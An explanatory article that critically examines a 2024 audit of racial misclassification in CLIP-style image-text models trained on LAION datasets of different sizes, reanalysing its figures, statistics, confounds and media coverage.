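# "The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling": does racial misclassification grow with training data?

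## What did the study test, and how?

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian et al., 2024) is an audit of racial bias in computer models that match images with text. A team of four led by Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. They tested how the labels these models give to photographs of people change when the models are trained on more data from the web. In the larger model design they tested, the version trained on about 2 billion examples gave Black and Latino men the label "criminal" far more often than the version trained on 400 million. In the smaller designs, the versions trained on more data gave these men that label less often.

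### The dispute over scale

Researchers had been debating various merits of ever larger datasets for some years. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) at Google trained a model called ALIGN on 1.8 billion images with their accompanying web text, skipping most of the usual cleaning. They argued that the scale of the collection "can make up for its noise". To test this, they trained the same model design on 3 million cleaned pairs from an older dataset and on 3, 6 and 12 million of their own raw pairs, then measured how often the model ranked a correct caption first for a photograph. It did so 18.9% of the time with the cleaned data and 8.1%, 15.8% and 23.8% of the time with the three raw sets, so training on four times as much raw data gave a better result than training on the cleaned set.

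This is good evidence about matching captions to pictures, but not about stereotypes. Jia and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and they warned that developers might need to rebalance web data to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. They also found that a small model gained little from training on the full dataset rather than a tenth of it, while a large model kept improving. This was an early hint that the effect of more data depends on the model.

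The claim about fairness came from Meta. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained models on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram photographs, without captions, and compared them with models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller standard collection of pictures, mostly of objects. In a test that matched faces by gender, a conventional ImageNet model did 24 percentage points better on men than on women, while the gap was 2 points for the largest Instagram model. That model also gave almost no animal or crime labels to faces.

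But Instagram differs from ImageNet in content as well as size, and Goyal and colleagues suggested that its many pictures of people explained part of the gain. Their tables also contain a closer comparison, between two models with the same design and training method, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a billion Instagram photographs. The Instagram model had a smaller gender gap but did not produce fewer harmful labels. Both models gave animal labels to fewer than 1% of faces in every group defined by gender and skin tone, and the ImageNet model gave slightly fewer.

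Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), by contrast, argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that size does not bring diversity. They were writing about text for language models, but much of that text comes from the same web archives. Access to the internet is uneven. Harassment also drives some groups off popular sites, and the places where they gather instead attract fewer links, so web crawlers are less likely to reach them. Filters then remove more pages. A filter based on a list of banned sexual words, for example, also discards pages that gay and transgender people wrote about themselves. If each step favours the dominant view, collecting more pages in the same way does not correct the imbalance. The argument is persuasive about what enters a dataset, but it does not predict whether a model trained on 2 billion examples will be worse than one trained on 400 million.

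None of these three papers varied the amount of data from one kind of source and then measured racial bias. The preprint *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) did, but it analysed only the large design. The 2024 paper added the smaller designs, which showed the opposite result.

### CLIP-style models and the LAION datasets

The study tested CLIP-style models, named after CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One part of such a model turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP. The training program takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text, which makes over a billion combinations. It then adjusts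 the model so that the true pairs score higher and the false ones lower. The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The model learns which words accompany which images on the web from these pairs alone, so it also learns people's habits in captioning faces.

A user can then sort images into categories that the model was not trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a list of labels, the model turns each into a vector, and the image gets the label whose vector is closest to its own. The method is convenient because anyone can invent a category, but this is also a weakness because, as Radford and colleagues put it, "the model will provide some result".

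OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so most attempts to reproduce the model rely on open collections, most commonly the LAION sets, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built the first of these from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images with alt text, the written description a page can supply in place of a picture, and dropped very short texts, very small files and duplicates. They then used CLIP to score how well each remaining image matched its text, and kept the best-matching pairs, about 413 million. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a later collection of 5.85 billion pairs. The 2.32 billion with English text form LAION-2B-en, the larger of the two sets in the study, for which the curators accepted slightly weaker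 matches than LAION-400M's. Both sets contain only pairs that an earlier CLIP-style model scored as similar enough, so neither is a plain sample of the web.

### The eight labels

Seven of the eight labels come from a test that OpenAI ran on CLIP. Radford and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, and gave the model 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen were combinations of race and gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), OpenAI's follow-up paper, identifies the model as a ViT-L/14, the same large design that Birhane's team later tested.

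The model gave one of the four non-human labels to 14.4% of Black faces and to fewer than 8% of faces in any other group. It gave crime-related labels most often to White faces (24.9%) and Indian faces (24.4%), followed by Black faces at 16.4% and East Asian faces at 1.3%. The figure of about 14% for Black faces covers only the non-human labels, but Birhane and colleagues cite it as if it covered all seven. The error matters because OpenAI's own model did not show the pattern of crime labels that the 2024 paper is best known for.

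OpenAI's researchers also found that the results depended heavily on the list of labels. Children had received many of the offensive labels. When the researchers added "child" to the list without changing the model, the share of three- to nine-year-olds given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%.

Birhane and colleagues kept the seven offensive labels, removed the 14 for race and gender, and added "human being". They chose the setting with the history of comparing Black people to apes in mind. In 2015 Google's photo application tagged pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", and the problem was still unsolved eight years later. In the 2023 preprint, Birhane and colleagues traced the comparison back to the thirteenth century and described how Europeans used it to justify slavery and colonial rule.

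The 2024 paper traces the history behind the label "criminal". Defenders of slavery depicted Black men as brutes. Racial science in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries then ranked white Europeans highest and Africans lowest, and this ranking outlived the laws it supported. Birhane and colleagues argue that the same idea survives in the modern United States in the figure of the Black man as "thug" or suspect, and that the prison industry helps to sustain it. Observers read violence into harmless acts by Black men but attribute violence by white men to mental illness. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which innocent Black people were seven and a half times more likely than white people to be convicted of murder. Because of this history, a model that repeats the stereotype adds to an existing harm, which makes the error worse than mistaking a cat for a dog. The history does not show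 how any particular model came to make the error, which is a question about data and training.

### From a photograph to a label

The photographs come from the Chicago Face Database (CFD), which the paper calls the Chicago Face Dataset. It contains 597 people: 197 Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. They gave consent, were paid, and chose their race and gender from fixed options. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background, and the study used only the pictures with a neutral expression, so clothing, background and expression cannot explain a difference between groups. The tradeoff for this control is a small sample. With only 52 Latino men, for example, a single photograph changes their "criminal" rate (the share whose top label is "criminal") by almost 2 percentage points.

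Birhane and colleagues shrank and cropped each picture to the format that the models expect. They placed each label in a short sentence, such as "A photo of a criminal" or "A photo of an animal", and had the model turn the 597 pictures and the eight sentences into vectors. This gave eight cosine similarities for each picture. A function called softmax then converted them into eight positive scores that add up to 1:

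score of label j = exp(100 × similarity of j) ÷ sum of exp(100 × similarity) over all eight labels

The multiplier of 100 matches the cap OpenAI set on the multiplier that CLIP learns during training. It magnifies small differences in similarity. The odds between any two labels are exp(100 × the difference in their similarities), so a lead of 0.01 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 0.03 gives about 20 to 1.

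In an invented example, a face has a similarity of 0.23 with "criminal", 0.22 with "suspicious person", 0.20 with "human being" and 0.15 with each of the other five labels. The top three similarities are close, but after multiplication, softmax turns them into scores of about 70% for "criminal", 26% for "suspicious person" and under 4% for "human being". The 70% score measures how well "criminal" fits the face compared with the other seven labels, with the differences enlarged by the multiplication, rather than a 70% belief that the person is a criminal.

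Softmax never changes the order of the labels, so the "criminal" rate does not depend on the multiplier. The rate can still vary widely, because all 597 photographs are compared with the same eight sentence vectors and the photographs are alike by design. A small shift in one sentence vector can therefore change the top label for many faces at once.

The model must also choose one of the eight sentences even if they all fit badly, and seven of the eight are offensive. A program that picked labels at random would give an offensive label to 87.5% of the people in the database. The only harmless option is a phrase that people seldom use to caption a portrait; "man" and "woman" were not on the list. The test is best suited to comparing models with one another, or one model's results across groups of people. Its percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would call someone a criminal in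 ordinary use, with ordinary labels available.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of labels, a synonym for "human being" or another sentence template could easily reverse the results. They say they did not tune the test to produce a scandal, because they made the most standard choice at every step, using OpenAI's labels and the template from the official example code. This addresses the charge of cherry-picking, but the study did not try other reasonable wordings, so we don't know how the results would look across them.

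### Fourteen checkpoints, three comparisons

The models came from OpenCLIP, a public library of CLIP-style models. It was the only source the authors knew of that offered the same design trained on LAION datasets of different sizes. They selected 14 checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) from about 120 models.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Checkpoints trained on LAION-400M | Checkpoints trained on LAION-2B-en |
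|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 150 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-B-16-plus-240 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| ViT-B-32 | 151 | 2 | 2 |
| ViT-B-32-quickgelu | 151 | 2 | 0 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 | 2 | 1 |

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns during training, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. In a model's name, "B" stands for base and "L" for large. The number after the letter is the width in pixels of the square patches that the model divides an image into.

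Only three of the five designs among the fourteen models, ViT-B-16, ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14, have a version trained on the larger dataset, so only these can show the effect of more data. Within each design, the two LAION-400M checkpoints are nearly duplicates, differing only in whether training stopped after 31 or 32 passes through the data. The study therefore compares small and large models using two small designs of nearly equal size and one large design, which also divides images into smaller patches. For the large design, every finding about dataset growth depends on one checkpoint trained on LAION-2B-en.

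## What did it find?

The 2023 preprint reported the first results and covered only the large design, ViT-L-14. Birhane and colleagues compared a checkpoint trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B-en. The "criminal" rate rose from 14.0% (13 of 93) to 77.4% (72 of 93) among Black men, and from 21.2% to 41.3% among Black women. The share of all 597 faces with "human being" as the top label fell from 18.6% to 9.4%.

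They also tested OpenAI's own CLIP model with the same architecture. It labelled 20.4% of Black men and 22.1% of Black women "criminal", close to the results for the LAION-400M checkpoint. It labelled only 13.4% of faces "human being". All three checkpoints therefore gave more than 80% of the people an offensive label, and they differed mainly in which offensive label they gave.

A developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy, the usual measure of quality, would have missed the change. The checkpoint trained on more data classified 75.4% of the images correctly, compared with 73.9% for the one trained on LAION-400M.

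The preprint also reports the average softmax score for "criminal", which changed less sharply than the misclassification rate. For Black men, the score roughly tripled, from 0.22 to 0.65, while the rate grew more than fivefold. If a label often has the second-highest score by a small margin, a moderate rise in its score can make it the highest for many more images.

### The small designs changed in the opposite direction

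The table gives the rates at which models classified men as "criminal", as Birhane and colleagues reported them in the 2024 paper, first for models trained on LAION-400M and then for models trained on LAION-2B-en.

| Men | ViT-L-14 (large) | ViT-B-32 (small) | ViT-B-16 (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.4% → 77.4% | 99.5% → 79.6% | 89.0% → 49.5% |
| Latino | 1.9% → 71.2% | 98.1% → 51.0% | 84.1% → 38.5% |
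| White | 8.1% → 61.3% | 89.3% → 33.3% | 62.6% → 26.9% |
| Asian | 0% → 28.9% | 88.9% → 9.6% | 41.8% → 9.6% |

The rate rose for all four groups of men in the large design, ViT-L-14, and fell for all four in the two small ones, ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16. The women's rates moved in the same directions, except that the rate for White women rose from 13% to 21% in ViT-B-16. In ViT-L-14, the rate rose from 21% to 41% for Black women, from 4% to 39% for Latina women, from 2% to 23% for White women and from 0% to 7% for Asian women. In ViT-B-32, the rate for Black women fell from 81% to 8%, and the rates for the other three groups of women ended below 1%. Averaged over all eight groups, the rate rose by 38 percentage points in ViT-L-14 and fell by 39 in ViT-B-32 and by 21 in ViT-B-16.

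The 12.4% for Black men in ViT-L-14 is lower than the preprint's 14.0% for what looks like the same test. Since 12.4% of 93 men is eleven and a half, the figure must be an average, apparently of the two nearly identical LAION-400M checkpoints, only one of which the preprint used. By the same arithmetic, the LAION-400M figures for each small design appear to average four checkpoints, which would include the variants ViT-B-16-plus-240 and ViT-B-32-quickgelu.

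When trained on LAION-400M, the small models labelled nearly every Black man "criminal", while the large one did so for about one in eight. With LAION-2B-en, the rate fell for the small ViT-B-32 and rose for the large ViT-L-14 until the two were about equal, with ViT-B-32 still slightly higher. ViT-B-32 was therefore still unsafe to use on Black men's faces. For the other three groups of men, the large model trained on more data was clearly the worst of the three designs.

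Birhane and colleagues also compared the designs by patch size. Among the models trained on LAION-400M, those with larger patches had higher "criminal" rates for every group except White and Latina women. Among those trained on LAION-2B-en, models with larger patches had lower rates for women. Only the large design uses 14-pixel patches, so a comparison that includes it cannot separate the effect of patch size from that of model size. However, ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have almost the same number of parameters, and their rates for Black men differed by 30 points after training on LAION-2B-en, so something about a model's design other than its size can clearly change the result a great deal.

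The abstract gives increases of "65%" and "69%" for Black and Latino men in the large models, and decreases of 20% and 47% in the small ones. These are percentage points, not relative changes. The rate for Black men rose from 12% to 77%, whereas a relative increase of 65% would have brought it to about 20%. The count for Latino men rose from 1 to 37 out of 52. The abstract attributes the decreases to the ViT-B models in general, but they apply only to ViT-B-32. In ViT-B-16, the rates fell by 40 and 46 points.

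### Did the models become more biased?

The "criminal" rate alone does not show how differently a model classifies two groups, since a model that labeled everyone a criminal would have a rate of 100% and no racial gap. The next table therefore compares Black and White men by the gap (the Black rate minus the White rate) and the ratio (the Black rate divided by the White rate), both calculated from the published percentages.

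| Design | "Criminal" rate for Black men | Black–White gap (points) | Black–White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | rose | 4 → 16 | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| ViT-B-32 | fell | 10 → 46 | 1.1 → 2.4 |
| ViT-B-16 | fell | 26 → 23 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

In the large design, the rate rose and the gap widened with more data, but the ratio fell. In ViT-B-32, the rate fell for both groups but much further for White men, so the gap more than quadrupled. This model therefore appears to have improved when judged only by the rate, but to have become far more biased when judged only by the gap.

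The ratio is the least helpful of the three measures here because it tends to shrink when rates are high. Once 61% of White men receive the label, the ratio cannot exceed 1.6, even if every Black man receives it. The ratio also depends on which outcome we count. In ViT-L-14, White men were 1.05 times as likely as Black men not to be labeled "criminal" when the training data was LAION-400M, and 1.7 times as likely when it was LAION-2B-en. By this count, the inequality grew in the large design and shrank in both small ones, the reverse of the trend in the table's last column.

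The gap is easier to interpret, as it is how many more Black men than White men per hundred receive the label. Among men, it widened in two of the three designs, one large and one small. Among women, it barely changed in ViT-L-14, going from 19 points to 18, and fell from 72 points to 8 in ViT-B-32. The conclusion that more data made the large model more biased and the small ones less so fits the rates well, but the change in the gaps depends on whether we look at men or women.

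The order of the groups could also change. With ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M, the "criminal" rate was 6 points lower for Latino men than for White men. With LAION-2B-en, it was 10 points higher. This reversal is some of the clearest evidence of a racial pattern in the large design, because a general tendency to call more men criminals would not by itself push the rate for Latino men above the rate for White men.

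Birhane and colleagues write that Black and Latin groups had the highest "criminal" rates in every model, whichever dataset it was trained on. Their own charts contradict this for Latino men in the large design and for Latina women in ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B-en, who had a lower rate than White women. The paper also gives 77% and 71% as the large model's rates for Black and Latin "faces", but these are the rates for men. With women included, the ranking is the same, but the rates are 58% and 55%, against 43% for White people and 17% for Asian people.

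### Where the "criminal" labels came from

Each photograph gets exactly one top label, so any increase in "criminal" labels means an equal decrease across the other labels combined. The table below gives these changes for ViT-L-14 in percentage points, taken from another chart in the 2024 paper. Unlike the rates above, that chart appears to use a single LAION-400M checkpoint for each design, which is why the rise for Black men is 63 points here and 65 in the abstract.

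| Group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

For Black men, the large model mostly replaced one accusatory label with another as the dataset grew. Almost the whole increase in "criminal" was matched by a fall in "suspicious person", a label that the checkpoint trained on LAION-400M had given to at least 65% of them. The share of Black men who received any crime-related label fell by about one percentage point.

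The share labeled "human being" fell most among White women, by 56 points, and Latina women, by 41. Most of the White women who lost that label were relabeled "suspicious person", and the rest "criminal". Among Asian men, the share labeled "human being" rose by 50 points, but "criminal" also rose, by 29.

When the percentages are converted back into photographs, "criminal" rose from 47 to 271 across all 597 people, a gain of 224. "Suspicious person" had a net loss of 169 photographs and "human being" lost 55, so about three quarters of the growth in "criminal" corresponds to the decline of "suspicious person". In the preprint, Birhane and colleagues emphasized a shift from "human being" to "criminal", especially for Black people. This partly describes the results for Black women but does not fit those for Black men. The share of faces labelled "human being" halved, as the preprint reports,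 but White women account for 50 of the net loss of 55 photographs.

The switch still matters because "criminal" is the more serious label. Calling someone a criminal means saying they have broken the law, while calling them suspicious only expresses a doubt. "Criminal" is also central to the stereotype whose history Birhane and colleagues trace. A system that labelled three quarters of Black men "criminal" would be worse than one that labelled them "suspicious person", and the finding that the "criminal" label was applied more often to Black men than to White men still stands. But the switch is a narrower finding than a model becoming worse at recognising people as human, and it depends on the list containing two labels with such similar meanings.

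In the small designs, the share of "human being" labels rose in every group. In ViT-B-32 it rose by 65 points for Asian men and 37 for Latino men, but by only 10 for Black men and 8 for Black women. For Black women in that design, "criminal" fell by 69 points while "suspicious person" rose by 62, so most of the apparent improvement again came from one accusatory label replacing another. In ViT-B-16, the "criminal" rate for Black women rises by about 10 points in this chart but falls by 11 in the averaged rates. Whether it rises or falls depends on which LAION-400M checkpoints one includes.

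The text of the 2024 paper does not always match its charts on these points. Birhane and colleagues write in one passage that "human being" became more common for all races and genders as the data grew. But in the large design it became less common for Black, Latina and White women and for White men, as they state later in the same section.

The abstract also contrasts the rise in "criminal" with a fall in the labels "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan". These were rarely the top label to begin with, so their rates could hardly fall. The chart shows no change in them in ViT-L-14 or ViT-B-16. In ViT-B-32 it shows three small decreases, the largest 1.8 points, each from a single photograph (one of a Black man, one of a Black woman and one of a Latina woman). The "criminal" rate also fell in ViT-B-32, so in no design did the animal labels fall while "criminal" rose. Even one such label on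 a Black person's photograph is a serious error, given the history, but three photographs are too few to establish a trend.

Birhane and colleagues also report two preliminary findings about facial features. The models' tendency to link certain faces with "criminal" correlated highly with the width of the face relative to its height and with the prominence of the cheekbones, both of which the CFD records. They warn that this could revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features. In a separate test, they replaced the eight labels with the CFD's eight combinations of race and gender. The models often classified Latino and Latina people as Asian with high confidence, and did so more often when trained on more data. Faces with a visible fold of skin at the inner corner of the eye seemed more likely to be labeled Asian, whatever race the person had chosen.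 This suggests that the models respond to facial features found across the racial categories in the tables.

### How the results were reported

Most public accounts left out the small designs. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), where Birhane was a senior adviser, said in the headline of its announcement that the larger the training dataset, the more likely a model is to classify people of colour as "criminals". That was true of one of the three designs. The press release correctly attributes the increases of 65% and 69% to the "larger ViT-L models", but does not mention that the rates fell in the smaller ones. It also presents the decline in animal labels for Black faces as a sign that reducing one problem can worsen another, but the published charts do not show this trade-off.

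A July 2024 Associated Press interview with Birhane, carried by ABC News as *AI industry is influencing the world*, makes broader claims still. Its introduction says the research showed that more online data leads image generators to produce racist outputs, especially against Black men. The study tested only models that choose labels for existing photographs, not image generators. Birhane says that darker-skinned women, and men in particular, tend to receive the labels "suspicious person" or "criminal" at a much higher rate. The "criminal" rates support this if she means higher than for White people. If she means higher after training on more data, it holds for Black women in the large design but not for Black men, whose combined rate for the two labels hardly changed in that design and fell in both small ones.

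Coverage of the preprint had similar problems, although it could not have omitted the results for the small designs, which had not yet been published. In its press release, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) called the checkpoint trained on LAION-2B-en "the larger model", although both models were the same size. This confuses dataset size with model size, a distinction on which the 2024 results depend. The foundation also said that this model was twice as likely to associate faces with offensive labels. The share of faces with an offensive label rose from 81% to 91%, while the share labelled "human being" changed by a factor of two.

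*More Scraped Data, Greater Bias*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the preprint's main percentages correctly and concludes only that larger datasets "can" push models toward greater bias. But it incorrectly reports that Birhane's team trained the models, when they tested existing OpenCLIP checkpoints. It also reports that "suspicious person" became more likely along with "criminal", whereas the later chart shows that the number of photographs labelled "suspicious person" fell more than the number for any other label.

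The condition about model size is sometimes missing from the 2024 paper as well. In the introduction, Birhane and colleagues state that the effect of a larger dataset depends on the size of the model. But in their historical discussion they write that a Black man becomes more likely to be classified as "criminal" as datasets grow, and in the conclusion that such errors get worse with dataset size, without limiting either claim to the large design.

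## Does the result show that more data causes more racial bias?

Such wording also presents dataset size as the cause of the errors. Comparing finished models can show that two checkpoints label the same faces differently, but the amount of data may not be the reason. Whether the difference is real is mostly a statistical question, and its cause depends on how other people trained the models.

### How much could be chance?

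The large design trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 72 of 93 Black men "criminal". If we treat these men as a random sample of the people who might have sat for such photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 68% to 85% (by Wilson's method). The LAION-400M checkpoint labelled 13 of the 93 "criminal", which gives an interval of 8% to 22%. The two intervals for Latino men are just as far apart. Birhane and colleagues call the increase statistically significant, and they are right in the sense that chance in the choice of faces is unlikely to explain it.

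Differences between groups are less certain, because a gap carries the sampling error of two rates. For Black and White men in the LAION-2B-en model:

gap = 0.774 − 0.613 = 0.161

margin = 1.96 × √(0.774 × 0.226 ÷ 93 + 0.613 × 0.387 ÷ 93) = 0.130

The gap of 16 percentage points could therefore be anything from about 3 to 29. The gap of 10 points between Latino and White men has an interval from −6 to 26, so we can't be confident that the model would rank Latino men above White men on a new set of photographs. This makes the reversal in their order weaker evidence of a racial pattern.

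More data made the model more biased, in the sense of treating groups more differently, only if the gap between groups grew. The measured gap between Black and White men grew by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Both tests used the same men, which probably makes the true margin smaller, but even in the most favourable case it is about 14 points, still larger than the increase. The study therefore shows that the large model called far more men criminals when trained on more data, and Black men more often than White men. It does not establish that the gap between them widened.

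These intervals don't account for chance in training. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. The large design was trained only once on each LAION dataset. The 12.4% average for the two LAION-400M checkpoints corresponds to 23 "criminal" labels for Black men. The checkpoint saved after 32 passes gave 13 of them, so the one saved after 31 passes gave 10, a change of three from one more pass in a nearly finished run. OpenAI's model, a separate run of the same design on a different 400 million pairs, gave 19. These counts are all far below 72, which suggests that chance in training is not the whole explanation, though two runs are very few to judge by.

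### What else differed between the checkpoints?

Birhane and colleagues held the design constant, but the engineers who trained the models were not running an experiment on bias and changed several things besides the training data. The table compares the two ViT-L-14 checkpoints, using the Birhane and colleagues preprint for the LAION-400M run and LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14* for the other.

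| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 0.41 billion | 2.32 billion |
| Filter threshold | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pairs seen in training, with repeats | about 13 billion | 32 billion |
| Average views of each pair | 32 | about 14 |
| Batch size | 38,400 | 79,000, later 86,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.001 |

The 13 billion examples amount to 32 passes through LAION-400M, which has 414 million pairs (Cherti, 2023). Counting repeats, the second model trained on about two and a half times as many examples, but it trained on each pair less than half as often. Its learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, was also higher. LAION reports that this run broke down a little before the halfway point, and that the engineers restarted it from an earlier save, using higher numerical precision. The small designs have a similar problem. Their checkpoint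 names indicate that ViT-B-16 and one of the two ViT-B-32 models trained on 34 billion pairs from LAION-2B-en, counting repeats.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, varied dataset size and length of training separately and measured accuracy. When they trained ViT-L-14 on LAION-400M for 34 billion samples instead of 13 billion, its accuracy hardly improved, but the extra training clearly helped on the larger dataset of 2 billion pairs. For the small designs, moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs left accuracy unchanged or made it worse at 13 billion samples or fewer, and improved it only at 34 billion. Longer training is therefore a serious rival explanation for whatever changed in the small designs, and perhaps a weaker one for the large design.

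Cherti and colleagues also ran two control experiments. Increasing the batch size from 32,000 to about 86,000 changed results by only 0.2% to 0.5%. A ViT-B-32 model trained on 400 million pairs drawn at random from LAION-2B-en did not differ significantly from one trained on LAION-400M. These results are reassuring about ordinary performance but provide little evidence about bias, since the rate at which Black men were labeled "criminal" rose more than fivefold while ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

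Their models would have allowed a cleaner test. They had trained ViT-L-14 on both datasets for the same number of samples, and they promised to release all the models in the study. The eight-label test only requires running 597 photographs through each model. If the model trained on the larger dataset had a higher "criminal" rate when both had seen 13 billion samples, we could rule out longer training as the cause. Models trained on the random subset would also let us rule out differences in source and filtering, because the subset differs from the full dataset only in size. Birhane and colleagues used the checkpoints in the OpenCLIP library, where dataset size and length of training changed together.

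### Averages over different designs

The design of the small models probably did not stay constant, since the LAION-400M rates appear to average four checkpoints and each design has only two. For example, the 88.94% for Asian men in ViT-B-32 cannot come from one checkpoint (52 photographs) or two (104), but it fits 185 out of 208, the total for four checkpoints. The 99.5% for Black men likewise fits 370 out of 372. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the two extra checkpoints are presumably those of ViT-B-32-quickgelu.

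The ViT-B-16 figures fit the same totals, which would mean they include ViT-B-16-plus-240. That model is larger and, according to the *OpenCLIP* documentation, needs about 50% more computation. The "before" figure would then mix two designs, while the "after" figure comes from only one of them. The LAION-2B-en figures for ViT-B-32 also seem to be averages, taken over two checkpoints. Separate results for those two would have shown how much models with the same design and training data can differ.

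The direction of the change for men is the same despite this problem, because the chart that appears to compare single checkpoints also shows the "criminal" rate falling for all four groups of men in both small designs. The size of the fall sometimes depends on which comparison is used. For White men in ViT-B-32, the rate falls by 56 points on the averages and 33 on the single checkpoints, while for Black men it falls by 20 and 19. The gap between Black and White men in that design therefore widens by 36 points on the averages but by only 14 on the single checkpoints, and 14 points is close to the margin of error.

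### Hateful text and the filter threshold

Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset is also of worse quality, so they do not attribute the increase in racial misclassification to size alone. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured one aspect of quality. They took 100,000 rows from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. They scored each caption with pysentimiento, an open-source program for detecting misogyny and racism, which gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. A caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5.

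The share of failures was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, or about 30 and 34 captions in every 10,000, a relative rise of 15%. The abstract's "nearly 12%" is a more cautious figure, measured from the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval to the bottom of the larger one's. The larger dataset also had a higher share of failures at every other cut-off tested, so the rise is not due to sampling or the choice of 0.5. But the rise is small. The estimated number of failing captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, almost entirely because the dataset is larger.

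Birhane and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the higher share of hateful captions in LAION-2B-en. The collectors may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl, or the looser filter may have let more bad captions in. For LAION-400M, LAION's curators had considered similarity thresholds of 0.28 and 0.29, found them acceptable in many cases, and settled on 0.3 to be conservative. They used 0.28 for the second dataset. Birhane and colleagues found no clear justification for the change and guess that the curators wanted to pass 5 billion pairs. If so, the second dataset is larger partly because its filter is looser, and comparing the two cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of filtering. Part of this could be tested with existing data, because both datasets record the similarity score of every pair. Anyone could calculate the share of hateful captions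 among LAION-2B-en pairs above 0.30 and see whether the difference from LAION-400M disappears.

The preprint also describes how a biased model could make later datasets worse. For four photographs of Black people, the similarity to "A photo of a criminal" passed 0.28 in the model trained on LAION-2B-en but not in the one trained on LAION-400M. A curator who filtered data using the LAION-2B-en model with that cutoff would accept that caption for those photographs. This is a reasonable warning about future datasets, but it can't explain the result, because the curators filtered both LAION datasets with the same older OpenAI model.

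The evidence linking the hateful captions to the label "criminal" is weak. The audit covers only text, so it does not show who appears in the pictures. A model could learn to associate Black men with crime from police photographs and news reports with neutral captions, which a hate-speech detector would not flag. Much of what the detector flags seems to be about sex. In LAION-2B-en, it rated as hateful 6.25% of the captions on images that LAION's own classifier had marked unsafe, a category that covers pornography, and 0.24% of the other captions. The detector also makes mistakes. One caption it flagged, with an aggression score of 0.517, was a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers. Birhane and colleagues say they know of no research on how the detector handles different varieties of English, and they cite a study in which hate-speech classifiers wrongly flagged African-American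 English more often.

The small designs are harder to explain this way. They trained on the same dataset, LAION-2B-en, with the same hateful captions, but their "criminal" rates for men fell. If the captions are to blame, there must be another reason why only the large model learned the association. Perhaps a model with more parameters can retain rarer patterns in its data, but the study does not test this.

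### Would other words have given another result?

Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels or another sentence template could reverse the results. They defend their wording as standard, but this does not rule out a reversal, because standard wording may still have unusual effects.

The result may depend on which labels the models could choose from. For Black men in the large design, nearly all of the rise in "criminal" was matched by a fall in "suspicious person". Without "suspicious person" on the list, the LAION-400M checkpoint would have had to give those men another label, quite possibly "criminal", and the rate might then have been high before the dataset grew as well as after. A different list could also produce a larger rise, for example if the first model labelled most faces "man" or "woman" and the second did not. Nobody can tell from the published figures which would happen.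 LAION cautions that CLIP's performance varies with the set of categories, and for that reason advises against even limited uses without testing on a fixed list.

The only other list that Birhane and colleagues report, the CFD's own categories of race and gender, adds little evidence. With the larger dataset, the large design classified 17.9% of Latina women as Asian women, up from 12.5%, and 11.5% of Latino men as Asian men, up from 7.7%. These are increases of three women and two men, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's model, which trained on about as many pairs as LAION-400M contains, made the same error for 41% of the Latina women. On this test, the difference between two datasets of similar size, along with any other differences in training, had a much larger effect than adding almost 2 billion pairs.

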